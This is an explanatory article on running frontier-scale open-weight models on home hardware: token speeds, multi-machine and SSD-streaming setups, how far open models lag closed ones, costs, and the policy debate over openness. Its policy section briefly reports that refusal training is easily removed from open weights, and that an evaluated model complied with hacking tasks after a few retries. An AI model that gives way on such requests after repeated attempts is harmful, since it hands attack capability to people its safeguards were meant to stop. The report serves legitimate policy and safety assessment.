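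These measurements also cast doubt on Daniel Han's forecast in the Hacker News discussion. He expected 30 to 40 tokens per second from machines with at least 140 GB of RAM and GPU memory combined. ubergarm's workstation had more than twice that much memory and reached at most half the forecast speed, although it was probably running a larger file than the 131 GB one.

### R1 on a 512 GB Mac Studio

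Apple's M3 Ultra Mac Studio can hold all of R1 at 4 bits, so its owner doesn't have to divide the model. A blogger called SomeOddCodeGuy tested R1-0528, DeepSeek's May 2025 update, on one of these machines with a prompt of 11,090 tokens. llama.cpp took 144 seconds to process the prompt and then wrote 1,662 tokens at 4.26 per second, for a total of about nine minutes. MLX, Apple's machine-learning software, took about four minutes with a comparable 4-bit version. An earlier post, *M3 Ultra Mac Studio 512GB prompt and write speeds for Deepseek V3*, gives results for the related model V3.

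| Model and program | Prompt length | Prompt tokens/s | Generated tokens/s |
|---|---|---|---|
| V3, Q4_K_M, llama.cpp | 4,192 | 64.0 | 10.89 |
| V3, Q4_K_M, llama.cpp | 12,384 | 58.8 | 6.67 |
| R1-0528, Q4_K_M, llama.cpp | 11,090 | 76.8 | 4.26 |
| R1-0528, 4-bit, MLX | 11,090 | 189.5 | 11.15 |

Bandwidth limits this machine to about 37 tokens per second, and llama.cpp reached only 12% of that with R1-0528. The hardware can't be the main reason for the low speed, since MLX was 2.6 times as fast on the same computer. The V3 results also show how much a long conversation slows generation.

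By the second post, these models needed much less memory for a conversation because llama.cpp had begun to support multi-head latent attention, DeepSeek's method of storing the KV cache in compressed form. With V3, the cache for 32,000 tokens took 154 GiB, too much to fit beside the weights in 512 GB. With R1-0528, a cache for twice as many tokens took 8 GiB.

Many reports gave 17 to 18 tokens per second for R1 on this Mac. It isn't clear which program produced that speed, so it may not be a llama.cpp result. It may also reflect a short prompt.

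### Borrowing memory from other computers

The RPC ("remote procedure call") backend lets llama.cpp use processors and memory in other machines. Radoslav Gerganov (2024) wrote it, and the project merged it on 14 May 2024. Each helper machine runs a program called `rpc-server`, which lets the main machine use the helper's GPU, or its CPU if it has no GPU. The main machine has the model file and treats the remote processors much like its own. By default, llama.cpp divides the weights and KV cache among the devices in proportion to their available memory, but the user can set other proportions.

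The heaviest network traffic comes at the start, when the main machine sends each helper its share of the weights. This can take minutes, so `rpc-server` has an option to keep a copy on the helper's disk for next time. The machines exchange far less data during generation. Arm's *Configure the worker nodes* lists this data as tokens and hidden states, which are the intermediate results that one layer passes to the next. For Llama 3.1 70B, a hidden state has 8,192 numbers, or 32 kilobytes at 32 bits each, while the weights take about 40 GB.

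Adding helper machines increases capacity but doesn't generate one user's text any faster, because the machines work in turn, as they do in EXO Labs' cluster of Mac minis. The operators of Discoverer, a Bulgarian supercomputer, warn that RPC will probably slow down a model that already fits on one machine.

Salvatore Sanfilippo, known as antirez and as the creator of the database Redis, measured that penalty in DwarfStar, his own program for running a few large open-weight models. DwarfStar can divide layers between machines in a similar way. DeepSeek V4 Flash, a smaller relative of V4 Pro, generated 30.59 tokens per second on one M5 Max MacBook and 24.67 on two, a loss of 19.4%. The connection mattered a great deal, as an earlier version of DwarfStar's documentation reports for the same pair of laptops:

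| Connection | Average round trip | Prompt tokens/s | Generated tokens/s |
|---|---|---|---|
| Thunderbolt 5 cable | 0.45 ms | 583 | 25.1 |
| WiFi | 77 ms | 251 | 10.7 |
| Internet, through a VPN | 152 ms | 115 | 3.6 |

Two machines can speed up prompt processing, however. While the second laptop works on one part of a long prompt, the first can start on the next. For a prompt of about 64,000 tokens, the pair was 1.85 times as fast as one laptop, even though the single laptop ran a smaller model file.

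Arm tested llama.cpp's RPC backend with Llama 3.1 70B in Q4_0 on three rented servers, one to coordinate and two to hold the weights. Loading took 490 seconds, and the model generated 1.75 tokens per second. The 249 GB file of Llama 3.1 405B is about six times as large, so if speed falls in proportion to size, it would generate roughly 0.3 tokens per second, however many servers of this kind shared the weights. This estimate is extrapolated from the 70B test.

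Mixture-of-experts models run much faster. AMD's *How to Run a One Trillion-Parameter LLM Locally* (February 2026) described a cluster of four Framework Desktop PCs, each with 128 GB of memory, linked by ordinary 5-gigabit Ethernet. The cluster ran a 375 GB file of Kimi K2.5 in llama.cpp at 9.45 tokens per second, falling to 8.30 once the text reached 8,192 tokens. Without flash attention, a way of computing attention with less memory traffic, the speed at that length was only 3.46 tokens per second. Long prompts remained slow, with the first token taking 40 seconds to appear after a 4,096-token prompt and four minutes after a 16,384-token prompt.

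The result is plausible, although AMD makes the chips and had every reason to tune the cluster well. Kimi reads about 12 GB of this file per token, and AMD rates the chip's memory at 256 GB per second, which limits generation to 21 tokens per second. The cluster reached 44% of that limit, within the range of EXO Labs' results.

llama.cpp's documentation calls the RPC backend "fragile and insecure" and tells users never to run the server on an open network. AMD's instructions make each helper accept connections on all its network interfaces. Arm's instructions do the same, but Arm explains that its servers' firewall rules block outsiders. A home cluster should be on a private network.

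### Streaming experts from an SSD

In 2026 several programmers went back to reading weights from disk, this time with programs that manage their own cache. With ordinary memory mapping, the operating system chooses which pages to keep without information about the model. A program written for a mixture-of-experts model can keep the always-used weights in memory permanently, fill the remaining space with recently used experts, and read a missing expert in large pieces instead of one page at a time.

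Dan Woods built one such program in March 2026 from a method that Apple researchers had published in 2023. He gave their paper to the coding agent Claude Code, which ran 90 experiments and wrote the code. Willison (2026) reports in *Autoresearching Apple's "LLM in a Flash" to run Qwen 397B locally* that the program ran Qwen3.5-397B at 5.5 tokens per second on a MacBook Pro with 48 GB of memory. The 2-bit weights took up 120 GB on disk, and only 5.5 GB of always-used weights had to stay in memory. But Woods had also cut the number of experts per token from ten to four, which changes the model, and Willison found the quality tests limited. Woods later found that the 2-bit version failed at calling outside tools. A 4-bit version, at 209 GB, handled them well and ran at 4.36 tokens per second.

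Others soon applied the technique to larger models and smaller devices. Willison (2026) reported that within a week Daniel Isaac was running Kimi K2.5 at about 1.7 tokens per second on a MacBook with 128 GB of memory. That is nearly eight times anonym29's speed with llama.cpp, though the Mac probably had a much faster drive. Someone else ran Qwen3.5-397B on an iPhone at 0.6 tokens per second.

Sanfilippo (antirez) added SSD streaming to DwarfStar and posted on 4 June that DeepSeek V4 Pro was running on his 128 GB M5 Max MacBook (Backlist, *DeepSeek V4 Pro streamed from SSD on a 128GB MacBook*, 2026). He expected 4 tokens per second, and siliconlab's *What to Buy for Local Inference*, a summary of one of his videos, puts the speed at 3 to 4. He reports 10 to 13 tokens per second on a 512 GB Mac Studio, where a 2-bit version fits in memory. With streaming, the laptop therefore runs the model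 at about a third of the Mac Studio's speed with a quarter of the memory.

Sanfilippo's 2-bit file compresses only the experts and leaves the rest of the model at higher precision. He says V4 Pro holds up very well in this form, whereas 6block withheld its own 2-bit files of V4 Pro because their perplexity was so high. Sanfilippo's evidence is informal, such as a C compiler he had the model write, so it doesn't settle how much the compression reduces quality.

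DwarfStar's documentation describes V4 Pro on a 128 GB MacBook as experimental and suitable for "inspection and occasional work". It advises users to start with reasoning off, then turn it on with a limit of 1,500 tokens. At 3 to 4 tokens per second, an answer of that length takes six to eight minutes.

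## How quickly does frontier-class capability reach individuals?

A claim that frontier AI reaches home users "within months" can refer to any of three delays. The first is the time an open-weight developer takes to match a closed model, whose weights are private. The second is the time hobbyists then take to make a compressed file that runs at home. The third is the time before a much smaller model that runs on an ordinary PC reaches similar scores.

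| Delay | From | To | Time |
|---|---|---|---|
| Open model matches closed model | GPT-4, 14 March 2023 | Llama 3.1 405B, 23 July 2024 | 16 months |
| Open model matches closed model | o1-preview, 12 September 2024 | DeepSeek-R1, 20 January 2025 | 4.3 months |
| Hobbyists get a compressed file | DeepSeek-R1, 20 January 2025 | Unsloth's files, 27 January 2025 | 7 days |
| Hobbyists get a compressed file | Kimi K3, 27 July 2026 | Unsloth's files, 29 July 2026 | 2 days |
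| Small model nearly matches closed model on a science test | o1, 5 December 2024 | EXAONE 4.0 32B, 15 July 2025 | 7 months |

### From a closed model to an open one

The 4.3 months for R1 come from *How far behind are open models?*, an analysis by the researchers who run the WeirdML benchmark. The analysis measures the time between the release of OpenAI's o1-preview, the first model to reach certain scores on several benchmarks, and the release of R1, the first open model to reach them. The delay is under seven weeks if measured from the finished o1, which OpenAI released in December 2024.

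The delay for Llama 3.1 405B depends even more on which closed model it is measured from. Meta presented it as a competitor to GPT-4o, which was ten weeks old when Llama 3.1 405B was released. The original GPT-4 was sixteen months old by then. People call both closed models "GPT-4-class", so a figure for the delay means little without the closed model's name.

Averages are more informative. In *Open models lag state-of-the-art closed models by 4 months* (2026), Jack Edwards and Luke Emberson of the research group Epoch AI found that the best open model trailed the best closed model by an average of four months between 1 January and 28 May 2026. For each day, they used an index that combines many benchmarks to find the last date on which the best closed model was not significantly better than that day's best open model. The average gap was six months when the open model's estimated score had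 to be strictly higher. Epoch AI had previously found an average gap of three months for January 2023 to October 2025.

The measured gap is usually longer on tests that developers can't see in advance. The US government's Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI) evaluated DeepSeek V4 Pro in April 2026. The model was about two months behind the frontier on the benchmarks DeepSeek had chosen to report, but about eight months behind on CAISI's own set, which included non-public tests. It beat Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.6 on all three mathematics contests but scored 44% to Opus's 60% on PortBench, a private test of translating programs between programming languages.

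Some of the private tests may exaggerate the gap. The WeirdML researchers point out that outside hosting companies sometimes run open models with faults that lower their scores. They also note that OpenAI has access to most of the problems in FrontierMath, one of the "private" benchmarks. Hosting faults probably don't explain CAISI's result, because CAISI ran the model itself and reproduced one of DeepSeek's published scores.

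The gap also depends on the skill. The UK's AI Security Institute tested hacking ability in *How Far Behind the Frontier are Leading Open Weight Models on Cyber?* (2026), and Epoch AI's *Open-weight models* lists a separate cyber estimate from October.

| Assessment in 2026 | Gap in months |
|---|---|
| Epoch AI, general index | 4 |
| WeirdML researchers, public benchmarks | 4–6 |
| WeirdML researchers, private benchmarks | 8–10 |
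| CAISI, DeepSeek V4 Pro | 8 |
| AISI, cyber | 4–7 |
| Epoch AI, cyber | 6–7 |

The WeirdML researchers found that the gap between open and closed models was smallest around R1's release and has grown since, so R1's four-month lag is a poor guide to the usual delay. AISI found that the gap in cyber skills has instead been shrinking; it had been 6 to 10 months for models released between January and September 2025. Both findings could be right, since they cover different skills.

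### From an open release to a home copy

Hobbyists compress new models quickly. Daniel and Michael Han took a week to compress DeepSeek-R1. They wrote that their smallest file could run very slowly on 20 GB of RAM, but recommended at least 80 GB of combined RAM and GPU memory, which a well-equipped home PC can have.

The first files of Llama 3.1 405B are harder to date. etemiz, who made four of the early compressed versions, gives no upload date but names the llama.cpp builds used, b3459 and b3484. Those builds date from the last days of July 2024, within about a week of Meta's release. The files can't be older than the builds but could be somewhat newer. etemiz also used a 16-bit conversion and an importance matrix that another hobbyist, nisten, had already made.

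By 2026 the wait was sometimes even shorter. Moonshot released the weights of the 2.8-trillion-parameter Kimi K3 on 27 July, according to ZimaSpace's *How to Run Kimi K3 Locally*. Unsloth released compressed files two days later, according to asadfaizee's *Kimi K3 GGUF*. But the smallest of them needs 610 GB of memory, more than any Mac has, and most hobbyists had no computer that could hold it.

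### From the frontier to one ordinary computer

Venkat Somala and Luke Emberson of Epoch AI (2025) measured how long it takes for a model that fits on one gaming GPU to match the best closed models in *Frontier AI performance becomes accessible on consumer hardware within a year*. The often-repeated figure of 6 to 12 months comes from this study. It applies to small models that appear later, not to running 405B or R1 at home, since even 405B is ten times too large for the study.

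The authors first calculated the largest model that a GPU can hold at 4 bits per weight:

GPU memory = weights + KV cache + working space

NVIDIA's RTX 5090 has 32 GB of memory, or 29.8 GiB. The estimate reserves 6.6 GiB for the KV cache of an 8,000-token text and 2 GiB for working space. That leaves 21.2 GiB, enough for about 40 billion parameters at 0.54 bytes each. For the older RTX 4090, the estimate puts the limit at 28 billion parameters.

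They then collected scores for the best open models under these limits and for the best closed models, fitted a straight line to each group's top scores over time, and calculated the average distance between the lines.

| Measure | What it tests | Average lag |
|---|---|---|
| GPQA-Diamond | Graduate-level science questions | 7.4 months |
| MMLU-Pro | Multiple-choice questions in many subjects | 7.3 months |
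| Artificial Analysis Intelligence Index | A combination of several benchmarks | 6.3 months |
| LM Arena | People's votes between pairs of answers | 12.4 months |

In a typical case, o1 scored 75% on GPQA-Diamond, and seven months later LG's 32-billion-parameter EXAONE 4.0 scored 74%.

The four measures are not independent, because the Artificial Analysis index includes the first two. Somala and Emberson warn that developers are more likely to optimise small open models for particular benchmarks, so the lag in real use may be somewhat longer. The long lag on LM Arena is consistent with this, because LM Arena uses votes instead of fixed questions. However, small models were catching up on LM Arena, gaining 125 points a year compared with 80 for frontier models.

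Long answers also need more memory than the study allowed for. Reasoning models can average 20,000 tokens per answer, and the study estimates that the KV cache would then take 15 GiB. By the same formula, an RTX 5090 would have room for only about 25 billion parameters. However, the study left out models that a user could run partly from ordinary RAM, and including them would shorten the lag a little.

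*Two Years of Local AI on a Laptop* (2026), an article on Hugging Face, asks a similar question about the most expensive MacBook Pro, which had a maximum of 128 GB of memory throughout the period. At five dates the author chose the open-weight model with the highest score on the Artificial Analysis index that met three conditions:

- Its developer had released it by that date.
- It fitted in 128 GB at a usable level of compression, normally 4 bits, though mixed 2-bit files also counted.
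- It generated at least 5 tokens per second on the best MacBook Pro then available.

| Date | Model | Index score |
|---|---|---|
| May 2024 | Llama 3 70B | 10 |
| October 2024 | Qwen 2.5 72B | 16 |
| March 2025 | Llama 3.3 70B | 14 |
| October 2025 | gpt-oss-120B | 33 |
| May 2026 | DeepSeek V4 Flash | 47 |

The improvement is large, and it came almost entirely from better models. But Artificial Analysis scores the full-precision model on a server, while the laptop runs a compressed copy. The author estimates that 4-bit compression lowers scores by 1 to 3 points, and that the mixed 2-bit compression used for V4 Flash lowers them slightly more. Qwen3.6 27B scored 46 and takes only 15 GB at 4 bits, so it may well be better than V4 Flash on a laptop. It would also fit on an RTX 4090.

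The March 2025 entry doesn't follow the article's own rules, because Qwen 2.5 72B was still available and scored higher than Llama 3.3 70B. QwQ-32B, a reasoning model released on 6 March 2025, would also have fitted. In Epoch AI's data, it scored 48 on an older version of the index, compared with 26 for the earlier Qwen2.5 32B. The jump between March and October was therefore probably less sudden than it appears in the table.

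The article also describes the rise from 10 to 47 as intelligence doubling every 10.7 months, more than twice as fast as Moore's law. An index of test scores doesn't support that comparison, since nothing makes a score of 40 twice as intelligent as 20. At that rate the score would reach 102 by May 2027, on an index with a maximum of 100. (The article gives about 75, which doesn't follow from its own figures.)

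### Do individuals now have frontier capability?

Someone with an RTX 5090, which cost under $2,500 in 2025, can run a model that scores roughly as well on benchmarks as the previous year's frontier models. Running the largest open models costs much more, and a shortage of memory chips raised the price in 2026. In March, MacRumors (2026) reported that Apple had stopped selling the 512 GB Mac Studio, which can hold R1 at 4 bits. About two months later, the most memory available in a Mac Studio was 96 GB, which Tom's Hardware attributes to both the shortage and demand from people running AI at home. Laptops also became more expensive. Fortune (2026) reported that the price of one MacBook Pro rose from $1,699 to $1,999 within a week in June.

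Apple announced a new Mac Studio in August, with a 512 GB memory version due in late October. *Mac Studio 2026* (Tsai, 2026) lists a starting price of $5,499 for the M5 Ultra chip with 96 GB, and $4,000 more for 256 GB. Until March, $4,000 bought an upgrade to 512 GB. For *Apple Mac Studio (M5 Ultra) review*, Dent (2026) tested a machine that cost $11,299.

Meanwhile the best open models grew. The smallest R1 file was 131 GB. Unsloth's *Kimi K2.6* recommends a 2-bit file that needs at least 350 GB of RAM, and the smallest Kimi K3 file is 594 GB. Unsloth's *Kimi K3* reports that this file's most likely next token matches the full model's 79% of the time. Many of the differences may be harmless changes of wording, but the file's perplexity is also much higher, at 2.58 against 1.46. The 861 GB file's most likely next token matches 90% of the time.

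MindStudio, a software company, describes Kimi K3 running on four Mac Studios that cost about $16,000 each. This setup took about four hours to build a web application from a prompt that a cloud service using closed models completed in about 15 minutes. The comparison covers one task and different models, so the ratio is only a rough indication. Waiting is a problem with R1 too. Generating 10,000 tokens of reasoning takes about 42 minutes at 4 tokens per second, which is close to llama.cpp's speed with a long prompt on the older Mac Studio.

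Hosted access to the same weights is far cheaper. According to CAISI, DeepSeek charged $3.48 per million output tokens for V4 Pro in the spring of 2026, so 10,000 tokens cost about 3.5 cents. The 256 GB Mac Studio costs at least $9,499, which would buy 2.7 billion output tokens. A 512 GB Mac Studio, running continuously at 10 to 13 tokens per second, would take six and a half to nine years to generate that many. The comparison leaves out hosted input charges and home electricity, but neither is likely to make the Mac cheaper for one person.

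Closed models also remain ahead. In June 2026, *How far behind is open-source AI?* (yaroslavvb, 2026) put the best open model, GLM-5.2 from the Chinese company Z.ai, at 51 on the Artificial Analysis index. That matched a closed model from 3.4 months earlier, but Anthropic's Claude Fable 5 had already reached 60. Kimi K3 came closer on DeepSWE, a programming benchmark, where Unsloth lists the full model at 67.5, Fable 5 at 70 and OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol at 73. Anthropic and OpenAI have released newer models since.

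In *Are Open Models Catching Up?*, Cloutier, Kan and colleagues (2026) write that "no one actually used R1 to do any economically valuable work", a claim too broad to verify. They think GLM 5.3 and Kimi K3, however, can do many of the coding tasks that earn Anthropic its revenue. Interconnects' *My bets on open models, mid-2026* (2026) predicts that open models won't keep up with closed ones in every area.

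People who run models at home can reasonably reply that they may not need the frontier. A reader commenting on the WeirdML researchers' analysis pays for Claude Opus 4.6 but sometimes chooses Qwen3.6 27B, because the weaker model makes it easier to keep understanding the code. A model that is good enough for a task is no less useful because a better one exists. Slow generation also matters less for a job that can run overnight. These are good reasons to run local models, but people who give them are conceding that the models are behind the frontier.

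### What people conclude for policy

Meta's chief executive, Mark Zuckerberg, made the case for open models in *Open Source AI Is the Path Forward*, published the day Meta released Llama 3.1 405B. He argued that organisations want to protect their data and avoid depending on one supplier. A week later the US National Telecommunications and Information Administration (NTIA) advised the government not to restrict open weights for the time being, but to collect and evaluate evidence and prepare to act if the risks grew. The NTIA's test was marginal risk, meaning the danger that open weights add to what closed models and other technology already make possible.

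That advice predates R1 and the cyber results of 2026. In its assessment, AISI accepts much of the case for openness. People can host open models privately, adapt them and rely on a version that no provider can alter or withdraw. But the developer also can't recall the weights, monitor users or ban them. Training a model to refuse harmful requests offers little protection, because anyone with the weights can often undo it easily. AISI didn't need to remove V4 Pro's refusal training, because the model only occasionally refused a hacking task and complied after a few more attempts.

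AISI sees the gap between closed and open models as time to prepare. Defenders with access to the best closed models get a few months to fix weaknesses before similar abilities become available without the same safeguards. AISI doesn't assume that the next open models will match the large jumps in cyber ability it saw in two closed models, Claude Mythos Preview and GPT-5.5, in April 2026.

Clem Delangue, the head of Hugging Face, argues that open models help defenders too. According to The Next Web's *Open-weight AI caught the frontier on capability. On safety, it didn’t* (2026), Hugging Face used GLM-5.2 to help defend itself during a security breach. Papadatos, a critic quoted in the same article, replies that attackers adapt faster than defenders, and that a hospital can't change its systems in a week, the way a ransomware gang can change its tactics. He thinks the industry "shouldn't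 open-source dangerous capabilities". As of August, the White House's voluntary framework for reviewing the cyber risks of frontier models reportedly didn't cover open ones.

Few of these arguments require anyone to run a large model at home.

| Argument | What open release alone provides | What home use adds |
|---|---|---|
| Privacy | The developer need not see the user's text, but a hosting company may | No company has to receive the text |
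| Independence | Another company can host the model if one stops | The user needs no host or internet connection |
| Weights can't be recalled | Copies remain in circulation | Little |
| Safeguards can't be enforced | Users can remove refusals | No host can monitor or ban the user |

Of the arguments for openness, privacy depends most on owning the hardware, although an organisation's own server would work as well as a home computer. For critics of openness, home use matters mainly if governments want hosting companies to detect misuse, because those companies can't monitor a model on a private machine.

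The size of the largest models offers little protection against misuse, because attackers can rent access to them instead of buying a $10,000 computer. AISI estimated that a simulated network attack using 100 million tokens would cost $1.19 with V4 Pro at advertised prices. Epoch AI found in October that GLM 5.3 could turn published Firefox security fixes into working attacks before users received the update, for about $1,000 each.
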